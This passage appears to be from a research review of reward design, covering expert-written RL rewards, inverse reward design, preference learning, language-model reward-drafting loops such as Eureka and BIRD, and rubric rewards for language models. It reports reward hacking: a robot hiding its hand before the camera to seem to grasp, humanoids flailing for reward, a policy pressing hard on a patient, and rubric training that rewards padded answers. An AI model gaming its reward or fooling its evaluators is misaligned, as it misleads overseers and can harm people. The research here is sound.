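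Booth and colleagues tested whether each final reward encoded the task by computing its optimal policy and comparing that policy's score with the best possible one, for every placement of the food and water. The table shows how many rewards passed when the food and water were in adjacent corners and when they were as far apart as possible.

| Grid | Participants | Valid when close | Valid when far apart |
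|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 × 4 | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| Both | 30 | 25 (83%) | 14 (47%) |

The researchers switched to the smaller grid after watching the first 12 participants struggle. Even so, more than half of the experts submitted four reward values that would lead an agent to learn the wrong behaviour in some layouts.

Some participants may never have seen the difficult layouts, in which the food and water are in opposite corners. The food and water moved to random corners each time a participant trained a new agent, and only a third of the possible placements are opposite. Someone who trained four agents had about a 20% chance of never seeing one of these layouts.

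### Scoring states instead of runs

The participants' spoken remarks while working suggest a more common cause. Here are the rewards that participants P25 and P23 wrote, next to the task reward.

| | Hungry and thirsty | Hungry only | Thirsty only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| P25 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1 |
| P23 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

P25 assigned a reward of 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, which P25 considered the best state, and −1 to being both, the worst. For the states in between, P25 thought avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. Each number is a sensible judgement of a single moment, but the learner maximises the total reward over a run, and it can collect 0.3 on every step for being hungry but not thirsty by standing at the water and drinking.

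Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance in the small grid. Thirst returns after ten steps on average. If the learner reaches the food in time, eats for ten steps and then walks back thirsty, it collects

9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7

over 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step. Drinking pays more than twice as much. Most trips would go worse than this one, because there is a 61% chance that thirst returns before the learner reaches the food. The optimal policy is therefore to drink forever and never eat, which scores nothing on the task metric.

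P23's reward has the same fault in a milder form. Drinking forever earns 0.5 per step. When the food is three steps away, a successful trip averages 0.71 per step, so the learner goes to eat. At nine steps, a successful trip averages only 0.50, and thirst interrupts some trips, so staying at the water earns more. Booth and colleagues found this reward valid when the food was close but not when it was far away. P23 had said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea.

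83% of the participants talked about ranking states by how good they were, while only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate or that the learner might visit some states more often than others. Booth and colleagues consider this focus on ranking the main reason for the invalid rewards, and note that non-experts who train agents by giving feedback have the same habit. One of the driving checks described earlier, which tests whether the better of two whole runs has the higher return, would have caught P25's mistake.

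### Rewards that suit only one learner

Trial and error can also overfit a reward to a learner, meaning that the reward performs better than some other reward with that learner but worse across a wider range of learners.

Booth and colleagues looked for this on a large scale. They let each of the four numbers take nine values between −1 and 1 and removed the obviously wrong combinations, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained Q-learners on each reward ten times per setting and ranked the rewards by the learners' scores on the task metric. Then they changed one setting and ranked the rewards again.

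They also compared Q-learning with PPO, A2C and DDQN, which use neural networks. Training each agent with these algorithms took between 3 and 11 minutes, so this comparison used only 107 rewards, all written by participants and valid in the easy layouts. The last column of the table is Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other.

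| What changed | Rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Five other pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.07 means the two settings agree on which of two rewards is better 53.5% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

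Some of this may be noise. If many rewards work about equally well, ten training runs are too few to rank them reliably. Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is optimal, as well as how fast the agent learns. But the largest reversals were real. Booth and colleagues retrained Q-learners 1,000 times on a reward of 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 2,000 runs, the learners averaged at most about 20,000 steps without hunger when the discount factor was 0.99, and at least 87,000 when it was 0.8.

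For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the plain task reward, which nearly every participant had chosen to modify.

The researchers then looked for overfitting in the participants' work. For the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, they trained new agents on every reward each person had tried, using standard versions of PPO, A2C and DDQN. Fifteen of the 22 (68%) had passed over a reward that, with at least one of the algorithms, clearly beat the one they submitted. With DDQN, one of P20's earlier rewards kept the agent free of hunger for about 28 of the 200 steps in each run, compared with about 0.2 steps for the reward P20 submitted.

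That 68% comes from a fairly lenient test. A difference of four steps per run with any one of the three algorithms was enough. The test also did not include the algorithm and settings that the participant had picked, and the final reward may have worked best with those. Overfitting a reward to one algorithm does little harm to someone who will never use another, but it becomes a problem when they switch or when other people use the same reward to compare algorithms. Booth and colleagues advise defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm.

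The study used a single small grid with a clear task metric, and 29 of the 30 participants were students. Real rewards usually have more than four numbers, which should make mistakes more likely, but people who work on a task for months get to know it much better than these participants could. Every participant had one hour, so the study can't show whether a second hour would have helped.

### More time or better feedback

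Two later user studies suggest that extra time alone doesn't help much. When Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people to choose between rewards, six spent longer and chose worse without the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient than with it. Three others made every choice correctly without it.

In the Lunar Lander study by Muslimani and colleagues, participants who didn't see the coefficient produced worse rewards, despite adjusting their weights slightly more often. Those who saw it also rated their workload about 30% lower. But neither group's rewards came close to Lunar Lander's built-in reward. Agents trained on the built-in reward landed on the pad every time, while those trained on rewards from the group that saw the coefficient did so 63% of the time.

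An algorithm did about as well as the better group. One of the researchers had chosen the clip they preferred from each of 148 pairs, and the algorithm fitted the eight weights to those choices. Agents trained on the fitted rewards landed on the pad 70% of the time. The difference between 70% and 63% could easily be chance, but the result suggests that an expert's time may be better spent judging clips than adjusting weights.

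The algorithm had an advantage in Lunar Lander, though, because someone had already chosen the eight terms. In two other simulated tasks, Muslimani and colleagues had a neural network learn the whole reward from thousands of comparisons derived from people's ratings. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to move forward, agents trained on the learned rewards scored about 1,010, while those trained on the hand-written reward scored 2,540. The scores were calculated with the hand-written reward, which favours the agents trained on it, but the gap is large.

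A better training method may also make up for a hastily written reward. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) gave non-experts a short time to write rewards for simulated robots. They revised each reward after watching videos of the policy it trained. With several of the final rewards, PPO did worse than with the carefully engineered originals. The paper's own method, HEPO, was more robust. It uses the written reward as a guide but requires the policy to do better on the task than one trained on that reward alone.

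### Treating the written reward as evidence

If experts' rewards are often wrong outside the situations the experts had in mind, a robot could take that into account. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. The robot works out which true rewards could have led the designer to write that one, and acts cautiously where those possible rewards differ.

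Their model assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. If w̃ is the list of weights the designer wrote and w is a candidate for the true weights, the probability of w is proportional to

P(w) × exp(β w·φ(w̃)) / Z(w).

P(w) is the prior probability of w. φ(w̃) lists totals for the robot's behaviour, such as steps taken and grass cells crossed, when it follows the written reward in the training environment, so w·φ(w̃) is the true return of that behaviour if w is correct. A larger β means more trust in the designer. Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written.

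Suppose a designer penalizes a robot 1 point per step and another 3 per grass cell. The training map has a four-step route across two grass cells and a six-step route on dirt. The total reward is −10 for the first route and −6 for the second, so the robot takes the dirt route.

Now suppose that the true penalty for grass could be 0 or 3, with equal probability, that β is 1, and that the designer could have written only two rewards, one leading to each route. If grass were harmless, the true returns would be −4 for the grass route and −6 for the dirt route, and the chance of the designer writing the reward that leads to dirt would be

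e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴) ≈ 12%.

If grass really costs 3, the chance is 98%. The probability that grass costs 3 therefore rises from 50% to 89%.

The written reward has no term for lava, and the training map has no lava. Suppose the true penalty for lava is equally likely to be 0 or 6. Both values fit the evidence equally well, so each keeps its probability of 50%. The robot then enters a new area where it can take a four-step shortcut across one lava cell or an eight-step detour on dirt.

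| Route | Lava costs 0 | Lava costs 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | −4 | −10 | −7 |
| Detour | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally goes through the lava, as does one that maximises the average of the likely true rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this by having the robot sample likely true rewards and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward, which here is the detour.

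The calculation takes a lot of computing because Z(w) depends on how the robot would behave under every reward the designer could have written. Finding that behaviour means solving a planning problem for each reward, and there may be infinitely many. One approximation uses a random sample of these rewards, but 1,000 sampled rewards and 1,000 candidates for the true reward still require solving about 2,000 planning problems. Another approximation treats the robot's behaviour under the written reward as demonstrations by the designer, and uses an existing method to infer the true reward from them.

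Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested both in simulated grids where lava appeared only after training. Robots using their method entered the lava much less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. The method also helped when two sensors whose readings had always matched in training gave different readings for the same cell. It worked less well when the robot had to rely on a classifier that had not been trained on lava and sometimes labeled it as the target.

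No human designers took part in these tests. The method can also make a robot too cautious. The researchers point out that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava.

Booth and colleagues' results support the basic idea, since far more of their experts' rewards were valid in the easy layouts than in the hard ones. But the results also expose a weakness in the model, which treats designers' mistakes as random and so can't correct for systematic ones, such as ranking states by how good they seem.

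### One reward per environment

Experts usually look for a single reward that works in all their test environments. A change that fixes behavior in one environment can break it in another, so they keep revising the reward. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets people write a separate reward for each environment, then combines the rewards using inverse reward design.

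A robot arm that has to keep away from both a vase and a person's head shows why this can work. Suppose any weight on the vase between 2 and 5 gives the right path in one kitchen, and any weight between 4 and 8 does in another. A designer who handles the kitchens separately can stop at 3 in the first and 7 in the second, although neither number works in both. The ranges overlap only between 4 and 5, so those weights work in both kitchens. The actual method uses probabilities instead of intersecting ranges, but it also narrows down the weights by combining evidence from different environments.

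Ratner and colleagues tested this on crowd workers, who adjusted weights with sliders until a simulated robot followed a path shown on the screen. Thirty people worked on a grid with five kinds of terrain, and 60 worked on a robot arm with four weights. Everyone tried both writing separate rewards, which were then combined, and writing a single reward. Writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time, averaged over the two tasks. The combined reward also cut regret, the return lost compared with optimal behaviour, by 69.8% in new environments. In the grid task, people rated separate rewards 5.49 for speed and ease of use, compared with 2.35 for a single reward.

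Part of the improvement might have come from inverse reward design, not from splitting up the work. To check, the researchers also applied inverse reward design to the single rewards. This improved them, but the separate rewards still did better.

Three follow-up studies, each with 80 people, tested when the method helps. The average reductions were smaller, at 25.7% for time and 43.6% for regret. The method worked best when each environment contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. With two, the task was easy with or without the method, and with all five, people had to balance every kind of terrain at once even when they worked on one environment at a time. The method saved significant time with five environments but not with three, seven or nine, although it lowered regret in all four cases.

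Researchers found that designing rewards took longer in environments where few rewards worked, but these environments were more informative because a reward that worked there was likely to be close to the true one.

These participants were not experts, and they could see the correct path. Real designers often have to decide what the correct path is, which may take longer than finding the weights.

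### Choosing the next environment to test

Ratner and colleagues left open how a designer should choose a few environments from a very large set. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has the computer propose the next environment. After each reward the designer writes, the computer updates its probabilities for the true reward, as in inverse reward design. It then looks for the environment where the designer's next reward would most reduce uncertainty about the true reward.

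Suppose eight candidates for the true reward are still equally likely. On an empty road, all eight might make a car drive the same way, so the computer would learn nothing from the designer's response. On another road, four might make the car overtake and the other four make it wait. A reward from the designer that works there would rule out four of the candidates.

He and Dragan tested this on a simplified driving task in which a car had to merge into the leftmost lane. With simulated designers, their method found good rewards faster than choosing roads at random or choosing the most crowded ones. It often picked roads that looked easy, including one with only two other cars where the current reward led to a crash. The crowded roads tended to resemble one another, and earlier versions of the reward had often already dealt with their problems.

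They then asked 14 robotics experts to design rewards over four rounds with each method, and counted violations such as collisions, stopping and leaving the road when the car drove in new environments. Rewards designed with the proposed environments caused the fewest violations. The experts also gave some of their worst ratings to drives with no violations, including several near misses, so searching for environments with many violations would have missed these problems.

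The method saves the expert time but requires a lot of computation. In each round, the computer has to plan a drive for every combination of possible reward and candidate environment. With 1,000 rewards and 100 environments, that is 100,000 plans. He and Dragan could solve them in large batches because their simulator was simple, but they say that training a reinforcement learner for each combination would be intractable. The method also needs a realistic collection of environments to choose from. The experts in the study all came from the researchers' own institution.

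### Two hours of coding or an hour of comparisons

An expert can also leave the reward function to an algorithm and only judge the agent's behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a neural network to predict which of two short video clips a person would prefer, and used its output as the reward. As the agent improved, they asked the person about new clips and updated the network.

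They used this to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, with about 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an announcement of the same work, reports that the team also spent two hours writing a reward by hand. Their formula multiplied the speed of backward rotation by

1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × backward speed.

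The robot learned to flip with this reward too, but the team thought the result was "a lot less elegant".

This is one comparison on one trick, and the researchers who gave the feedback also judged the result. A backflip probably suits the method well because it is easy to recognise and hard to describe in code.

Other tasks gave more mixed results. On eight simulated robotics tasks that already had hand-written rewards, agents trained on 700 comparisons by contractors did nearly as well as agents trained on those rewards. In one task, a four-legged robot did better with the comparisons, apparently because the contractors had been told to prefer clips in which it stood upright. The hand-written reward also included a bonus for standing upright, but it was less effective. On seven Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 comparisons usually learned a good deal but often fell short of those trained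 on the game's score. In a driving game, people preferred clips showing any progress towards passing other cars, and the agents beat those trained with the same algorithm on the score. In Q*bert, the agents trained on comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. Christiano and colleagues estimated that about five hours of labelling for an Atari game would cost $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

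Unlike writing a reward, comparing an agent's behaviours has to continue during training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, some agents learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. Agents can also fool the person judging them. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The team fixed this by adding lines to the picture that made depth easier to judge.

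## Having a language model draft the reward

Since 2023, researchers have built systems in which a language model takes over the trial and error of reward design. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the loop these systems share and introduces BIRD, a benchmark for comparing them.

### One round of the loop

In one run from the benchmark, a simulated robot arm had to press a button. The round went as follows.

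1. A language model read a description of the task and the simulator's code, without the reward that came with it, and wrote eight reward functions.
2. A program checked that each function ran without errors. All eight passed.
3. A standard learning algorithm trained a separate policy on each reward for a million steps.
4. The system tested the eight policies. The best one succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did.
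5. The system kept the best reward and reported to the model how each of its terms, such as those for reaching and pressing the button, had changed during training. The model used the report to revise the reward.

The loop then repeats, typically for about five rounds. Training takes most of the computation, so some systems screen the rewards more strictly beforehand. CARD, for example, keeps recordings of earlier runs and skips training with any reward that fails to rank the successful runs above the failed ones.

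The same model wrote all eight rewards from the same information, yet the results ranged from 0% to 89%. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, measured how much success depends on which draft is used. They trained agents with every combination of five model-written rewards and five random seeds in a small grid world where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The choice of reward explained an estimated 96% of the variation in success. On two robot-control tasks, the estimates were 19% and 7%, so trying more drafts may help less there.

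### Eureka

Most later systems are based on *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 wrote 16 rewards per round for five rounds, and the researchers ran the whole search five times, for a total of 400 rewards per task.

"Eureka: Human-Level Reward Design via Coding Large Language Models" compares Eureka's rewards with those written by the researchers who designed the tasks, using 29 simulated tasks and ten kinds of robot. It reports that Eureka's rewards did better on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. For nine of the tasks, it uses a scale on which an agent trained on the plain task metric scores 0 and one trained on the human reward scores 1. If those two agents earned 20 and 60 points, an agent that earned 80 would score 1.5.

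The 83% seems to include ties. In the detailed results, Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on all nine of these tasks and on 15 of the other 20, for a total of 24 of 29 (83%). Eureka had the advantage of choosing its rewards by the same metric that decided the comparison, but it was also at a disadvantage because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human rewards.

Human knowledge still helped. When Ma and colleagues started the search from a human-written reward, the result beat both that reward and the usual Eureka reward on every task they tried, even when the human reward was poor. They suggest that designers know which variables matter but are less skilled at combining them into a reward. In another test, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and described what to change. Most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred the resulting gait to the one from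 Eureka's original best reward, although the new gait was slightly slower.

Later systems keep the loop but change parts of it. REvolve maintains several groups of candidates instead of a single best candidate, and RF-Agent searches a tree of possible revisions. *R²E* (2026) divides the work among specialised roles and keeps a pool of the best rewards so far. *MLREF* (2026) reuses individual terms from earlier rewards, and reports beating the best previous methods by 25.2% on locomotion and 6.6% on manipulation. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) runs a Eureka-style loop with a newer language model, GPT-6 Astra, but only as a baseline and with two rounds of two candidates.

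### Watching the agent as well as scoring it

Eureka's reports to the language model contain only numbers, which don't show whether a robot delivered a package by pushing or throwing it. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, used a model that can interpret images to judge the agent's behavior. Their system, RDA, splits the instruction into subtasks and writes a reward term for each. After training, the model watches the agent, scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains what went wrong. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score and revises both the subtasks and the reward. It never uses the benchmark's own measure of success.

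In one task, a humanoid robot had to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target. An early policy leaned on the package with its torso. The model detected the weak hand contact and changed the reward, multiplying the term for moving the package forward by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. If the left hand scored 0.8 and the right hand 0.1, the robot would keep only 10% of the forward reward, and if it pushed with its torso alone, it would get none.

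The researchers compared RDA with Eureka and with the benchmarks' hand-written rewards. RDA and Eureka used the same language model and computing budget. GPT-4.1 used videos to rate how well each policy followed the instruction, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Measure | Hand-written | Eureka | RDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks | Follows instruction | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
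| 12 tabletop tasks | Success rate | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Follows instruction | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

On the humanoid tasks, RDA succeeded 42% of the time, slightly less often than Eureka, while the hand-written rewards succeeded 8% of the time. Success rates alone can mislead, however. In the package task, RDA's robot soon delivered the package every time, but its rating for following the instruction was only 0.30 at first and rose to 0.68 in later rounds.

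These ratings may favour RDA, because one model watches the video to pick its rewards and another model from the same company grades the result. Lee and colleagues report no ratings by people. RDA also needs a full training run for every candidate reward, which EARS avoids by asking about imagined runs. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball kept the robot from learning to throw it.

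### Diagnosing a bad draft

Wang and colleagues treat a failed reward as a bug to find and fix. They read rewards that a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had written for grid worlds, and found two common faults. Some rewards gave so much for routine moves that this outweighed the reward for reaching the goal. One gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. This resembles the mistake of the human designers who scored each state separately and forgot that rewards add up. In other rewards, the model had misunderstood the simulator, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for actions. A rarer fault was a bonus too small to have any effect.

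Their system trains an agent briefly on each draft and applies simple rules to the results. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, the system warns the model that the agent may be collecting bonuses without finishing the task. The model can revise the reward up to three times. The table gives success rates on four of the nine grid worlds.

| Task | No added reward | One draft | Revised drafts | Hand-written |
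|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Key in a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Revision helped most where the task had clear intermediate steps. On the last two tasks, agents did best with no added reward.

Further tests suggest that the warnings were not the main cause of the improvement. When the model received the success rate and average reward but no description of common faults, success fell to 68.6% on the key-and-door task and 11.5% in the corridor. With a fixed list of common faults but no warnings about its own draft, success reached 87.6% and 70.7%. The researchers then supplied the same list and a full description of the simulator for the first draft, and tested three language models on both tasks. After correction for multiple tests, revision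 made no statistically significant difference in any of the six comparisons. Much of the benefit may therefore come from telling the model about common mistakes before it starts.

The rules also raised false alarms. In tasks where a simulated body has to run or hop, the simulator never reports a success, so every good policy had a high reward and a recorded success rate of zero. The system warned of reward hacking in every round, and the model responded by removing useful terms. On the hopping task, agents scored 525 with this process and 882 when trained for the same total number of episodes on the simulator's ordinary reward. New rules based on whether the return was rising or falling stopped the false alarms but did not reliably improve the agents.

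### Which parts of the loop matter

Each of these systems used its own tasks, language model and training budget, which makes their results hard to compare. BIRD expresses 14 published methods as settings of one shared program. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses it to compare six of them: Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, R*, CARD and RDA. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Every method except CARD trained 40 policies per search, eight in each of five rounds.

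The 21 tasks came from four collections. MuJoCo has simple simulated bodies, Meta-World has a robot arm at a table, Assistax has robots that help patients, and HumanoidBench has humanoids. REvolve did best on every collection except HumanoidBench, where RDA did better. None of the other methods was consistently better than the rest. CARD used about a tenth as much training as the others and did worse, but by less than that difference would suggest.

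The researchers then took 30 design choices, some from published methods and some of their own, and switched each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever it applied. Across nine tasks, only four clearly helped:

- testing the policy from the point in training when it earned the most under its own reward, instead of the final policy
- ranking candidates by task success
- summarising the feedback for the model
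- letting the model see the last four turns of its conversation.

With 30 choices, about one could have looked helpful by chance. Choices with no clear benefit included giving the model tips on reward design and reporting on each term of the reward separately. The result for separate reports is surprising because Ma and colleagues found that Eureka's average score fell by 28.6% without them. Newer models may need such reports less, or nine tasks may be too few to detect the benefit.

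The researchers also tested whether revising rewards works better than simply writing more of them. Keeping the total at 16 candidates, they compared writing all of them at once with spreading them over up to 16 rounds. The number of rounds made little difference on seven of ten Meta-World tasks. On the other three, writing all the candidates at once gave the worst results, so feedback seems to help when the first drafts don't already solve the task.

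The researchers also looked for a better combination. They started with RDA, tried 24 variations on four Meta-World tasks, and stopped when one raised the success rate by 21 percentage points. This recipe, ERA-U, adds five choices to RDA:

- The model describes its plan before writing the code.
- The system tests the policy from the point in training when it earned the most under its own reward.
- The judge gives a continuous score.
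- The judge sees numbers from the simulator as well as images.
- A new reward replaces the current best only if it scores higher.

A second recipe, ERA-S, differs only in that it ranks candidates by the benchmark's own reward, called the reference reward, instead of the judge's score.

ERA-S ranked first overall and ERA-U second, and both kept their places when the researchers left out every task they had used during development. But excluding one task on which every method got full marks, ERA-S had the best average on nine of 20 tasks, and older methods did on seven.

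These searches found rewards that trained better policies but were no closer to the benchmark's own reward. On Meta-World, the EPIC distance from the benchmark's reward rose slightly over five rounds for all four methods tested, and a smaller distance did not predict a higher score.

The loop replaces a designer's hours with computation. The HumanoidBench searches took about 24 hours each on a high-end graphics processor.

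### High scores and strange behaviour

A better score is useful only if the score measures what the designer wants. To check this for *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two members of the research team rated 257 video clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated how fully the robot completed the task and, for most clips, how natural its behaviour looked. The table shows benchmark scores and completion ratings, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rank correlation between them.

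| Tasks | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

On HumanoidBench, the clips showed 67 policies for walking and crawling. Nine of them earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Many of the robots moved forward by flailing. The walking reward multiplies terms for standing upright, moving at about one metre per second and using little effort, none of which requires an ordinary walk.

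The researchers ruled out training as the cause by programming two absurd policies by hand. One hopped along facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much as the trained policies. The reference reward therefore has a loophole, and a search that ranks candidates by it can't distinguish walking from flailing.

On Assistax, people rated policies higher than the benchmark did because the robot's arm often reached the patient and looked right, and they couldn't tell from the video whether the tool was touching the target. One policy for scratching an itch scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

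The study is weak evidence about what people in general consider natural, because it had only two raters and both co-wrote the paper. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.54 for naturalness and 0.83 for completion. Still, few people would call the humanoids' movements walking, and the force on the patient's arm doesn't depend on the raters' opinions.

### Separate rewards for what to do and how to do it

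An agent can behave more naturally if its reward specifies how to do the task as well as what to achieve. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, did this for agents that work at two levels. The upper level picks the next subtask, such as "pick up an egg", and the lower level chooses the individual movements. Their system, L2HR, has a language model write a separate reward for each level.

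In one household task, the agent had to carry apples and eggs to a sink. The user wanted it to alternate between apples and eggs, and to avoid a stool whenever it was fetching or delivering an egg. Alternating depends on what the agent did last, as in the cleaning robot's task, so a single reward based on the current state and action can't express it. L2HR's upper reward can, because it also depends on the previous subtask.

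GPT-4o wrote 24 candidates of each kind for three simulated settings. The researchers discarded the candidates that prevented the agent from finishing the task, then counted how many of the remaining policies followed the user's wishes as well as possible.

| Setting | Single reward | Two-level reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue supplies | 12.5% | 69% |
| Apples and eggs | 0% | 62.5% |
| Salad | 10% | 93% |

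In the salad task, the user wanted the agent to chop the vegetables in a certain order. A single reward could have expressed this, but it would have had to determine from coordinates which vegetable the agent was chopping, and only one of the model's drafts did this correctly. Thirty people watched videos from two of the settings, and their ratings agreed with the numerical results. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the chopping order 4.47 with two-level rewards and 1.70 with single rewards.

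The comparison is not entirely even. For the single reward, the model received one combined description. For the two-level version, it received a list of subtasks and separate wishes for each level, so someone had to divide the task and the wishes before the model began.

### What is left for the expert

Eureka automated reward writing, but it depended on simulators and task metrics that people had already built. In systems like this, an expert still has to describe the task, supply a score for ranking the candidate rewards, and judge whether the resulting behaviour is acceptable.

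A task description can be wrong or incomplete. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports inaccurate task descriptions in its own study. Even a correct description may produce the wrong reward. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey, mentions a generated reward for folding a chair that encouraged the robot to unfold it, and another search that taught pushing when the designers wanted picking up. The expert also decides which facts about the simulation the reward can use, and adding more facts doesn't always help. When Wang and colleagues removed written descriptions of events from the corridor task, success rose from 55% to 87% in a test with five seeds, apparently because the model had been writing overly specific rules about those events.

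Expertise enters most obviously through the score for ranking candidates, because a benchmark score is an expert's description of the task. RDA and ERA-U are therefore the best test of whether automated reward design can work without an expert. Neither uses the benchmark score during a search, yet ERA-U outperformed Eureka, RF-Agent, R* and CARD, which all use it. This is good evidence that a search can find useful rewards without a hand-written score.

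The ERA-U result is weaker evidence that nobody needs to know the task. The researchers used benchmark scores to choose among the 24 variations that led to ERA-U, so expert knowledge shaped the method even though individual searches didn't use it. Lee and colleagues wrote the instructions for RDA's humanoid tasks themselves because the benchmark had none. L2HR also works without a score for how well the behavior matches the user's wishes, but it needs an existing task reward and a reward for completing each subtask.

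The automated judge also needs checking. In the BIRD study, some camera angles hid the part of the scene that mattered, and the judge scored those clips anyway. People noticed the problem and made new videos. On policies with low benchmark scores, the judge's ratings were about as accurate as people's. On high-scoring policies, the judge's ratings differed from the benchmark by an average of about 0.42 on a 0-to-1 scale, almost twice as much as on low-scoring ones, while people's ratings stayed within about 0.23. The ranking of policies may therefore become less reliable as a search finds better ones.

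*Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), another survey, describes newer systems in which agents rewrite the policy and the training code as well as the reward. One of these systems, ENPIRE, first uses human feedback to build its procedures for resetting the robot, keeping it safe and verifying results, and only then lets the agents change the code.

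## Expert-written rubrics as rewards for language models

When a language model trains on maths or programming, an answer key or a set of tests can supply the reward. There is no answer key for a question like "My baby has a fever, what should I do?", which has many good answers and some dangerous ones. For such questions, experts write a rubric, a list of criteria worth different numbers of points. A second language model, the judge, reads each answer and marks every criterion as met or not met. A formula, usually a weighted sum, turns the marks into a reward.

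Experts often write a new rubric for every question, whereas a robot's designer typically writes one reward function for the whole task.

### Scoring one answer

Suppose a doctor writes four criteria for the question about the fever, and the judge marks an answer as follows.

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Says that a young baby with a fever needs urgent medical care | 5 | Yes |
| Mentions trouble breathing as a warning sign | 3 | No |
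| Advises giving plenty of fluids | 2 | Yes |
| Recommends aspirin, which can harm children | −4 | Yes |

The highest possible total is 5 + 3 + 2 = 10, so the reward is (5 + 2 − 4)/10 = 0.3. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric training in medicine, gives this as the standard formula, with negative totals raised to 0. An answer that only recommended aspirin would therefore score 0, the same as a blank answer.

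*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) instead gives credit for each penalty that an answer avoids and divides by all 14 points. The same answer then scores 7/14 = 0.5, and the blank page scores 4/14 ≈ 0.29 for not mentioning aspirin.

Most of the studies described here use a training method called GRPO. The model writes a batch of answers to the same question, often 8 or 16, and the judge scores them all. Training then makes the answers that scored above the batch's average more likely and the rest less likely.

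Suppose another answer in the batch repeats the first one and adds a list of thirty symptoms, with trouble breathing listed twenty-second. The judge marks the second criterion as met, and the reward doubles to 0.6. Training pushes the model towards this answer, even though it still recommends aspirin and makes the parent read more to find the advice about urgent care.

### The physicians behind HealthBench

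HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the main example of expert-written rubrics. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the company built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. It has 5,000 realistic health conversations, some synthetic and some from people who were trying to make models fail.

Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) report in *Health-SCORE* that physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria. That is nearly ten per conversation and about 180 per physician. They describe such rubrics as costly and hard to scale. If each criterion took five minutes to write and check, which is only a guess, the whole set would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person.

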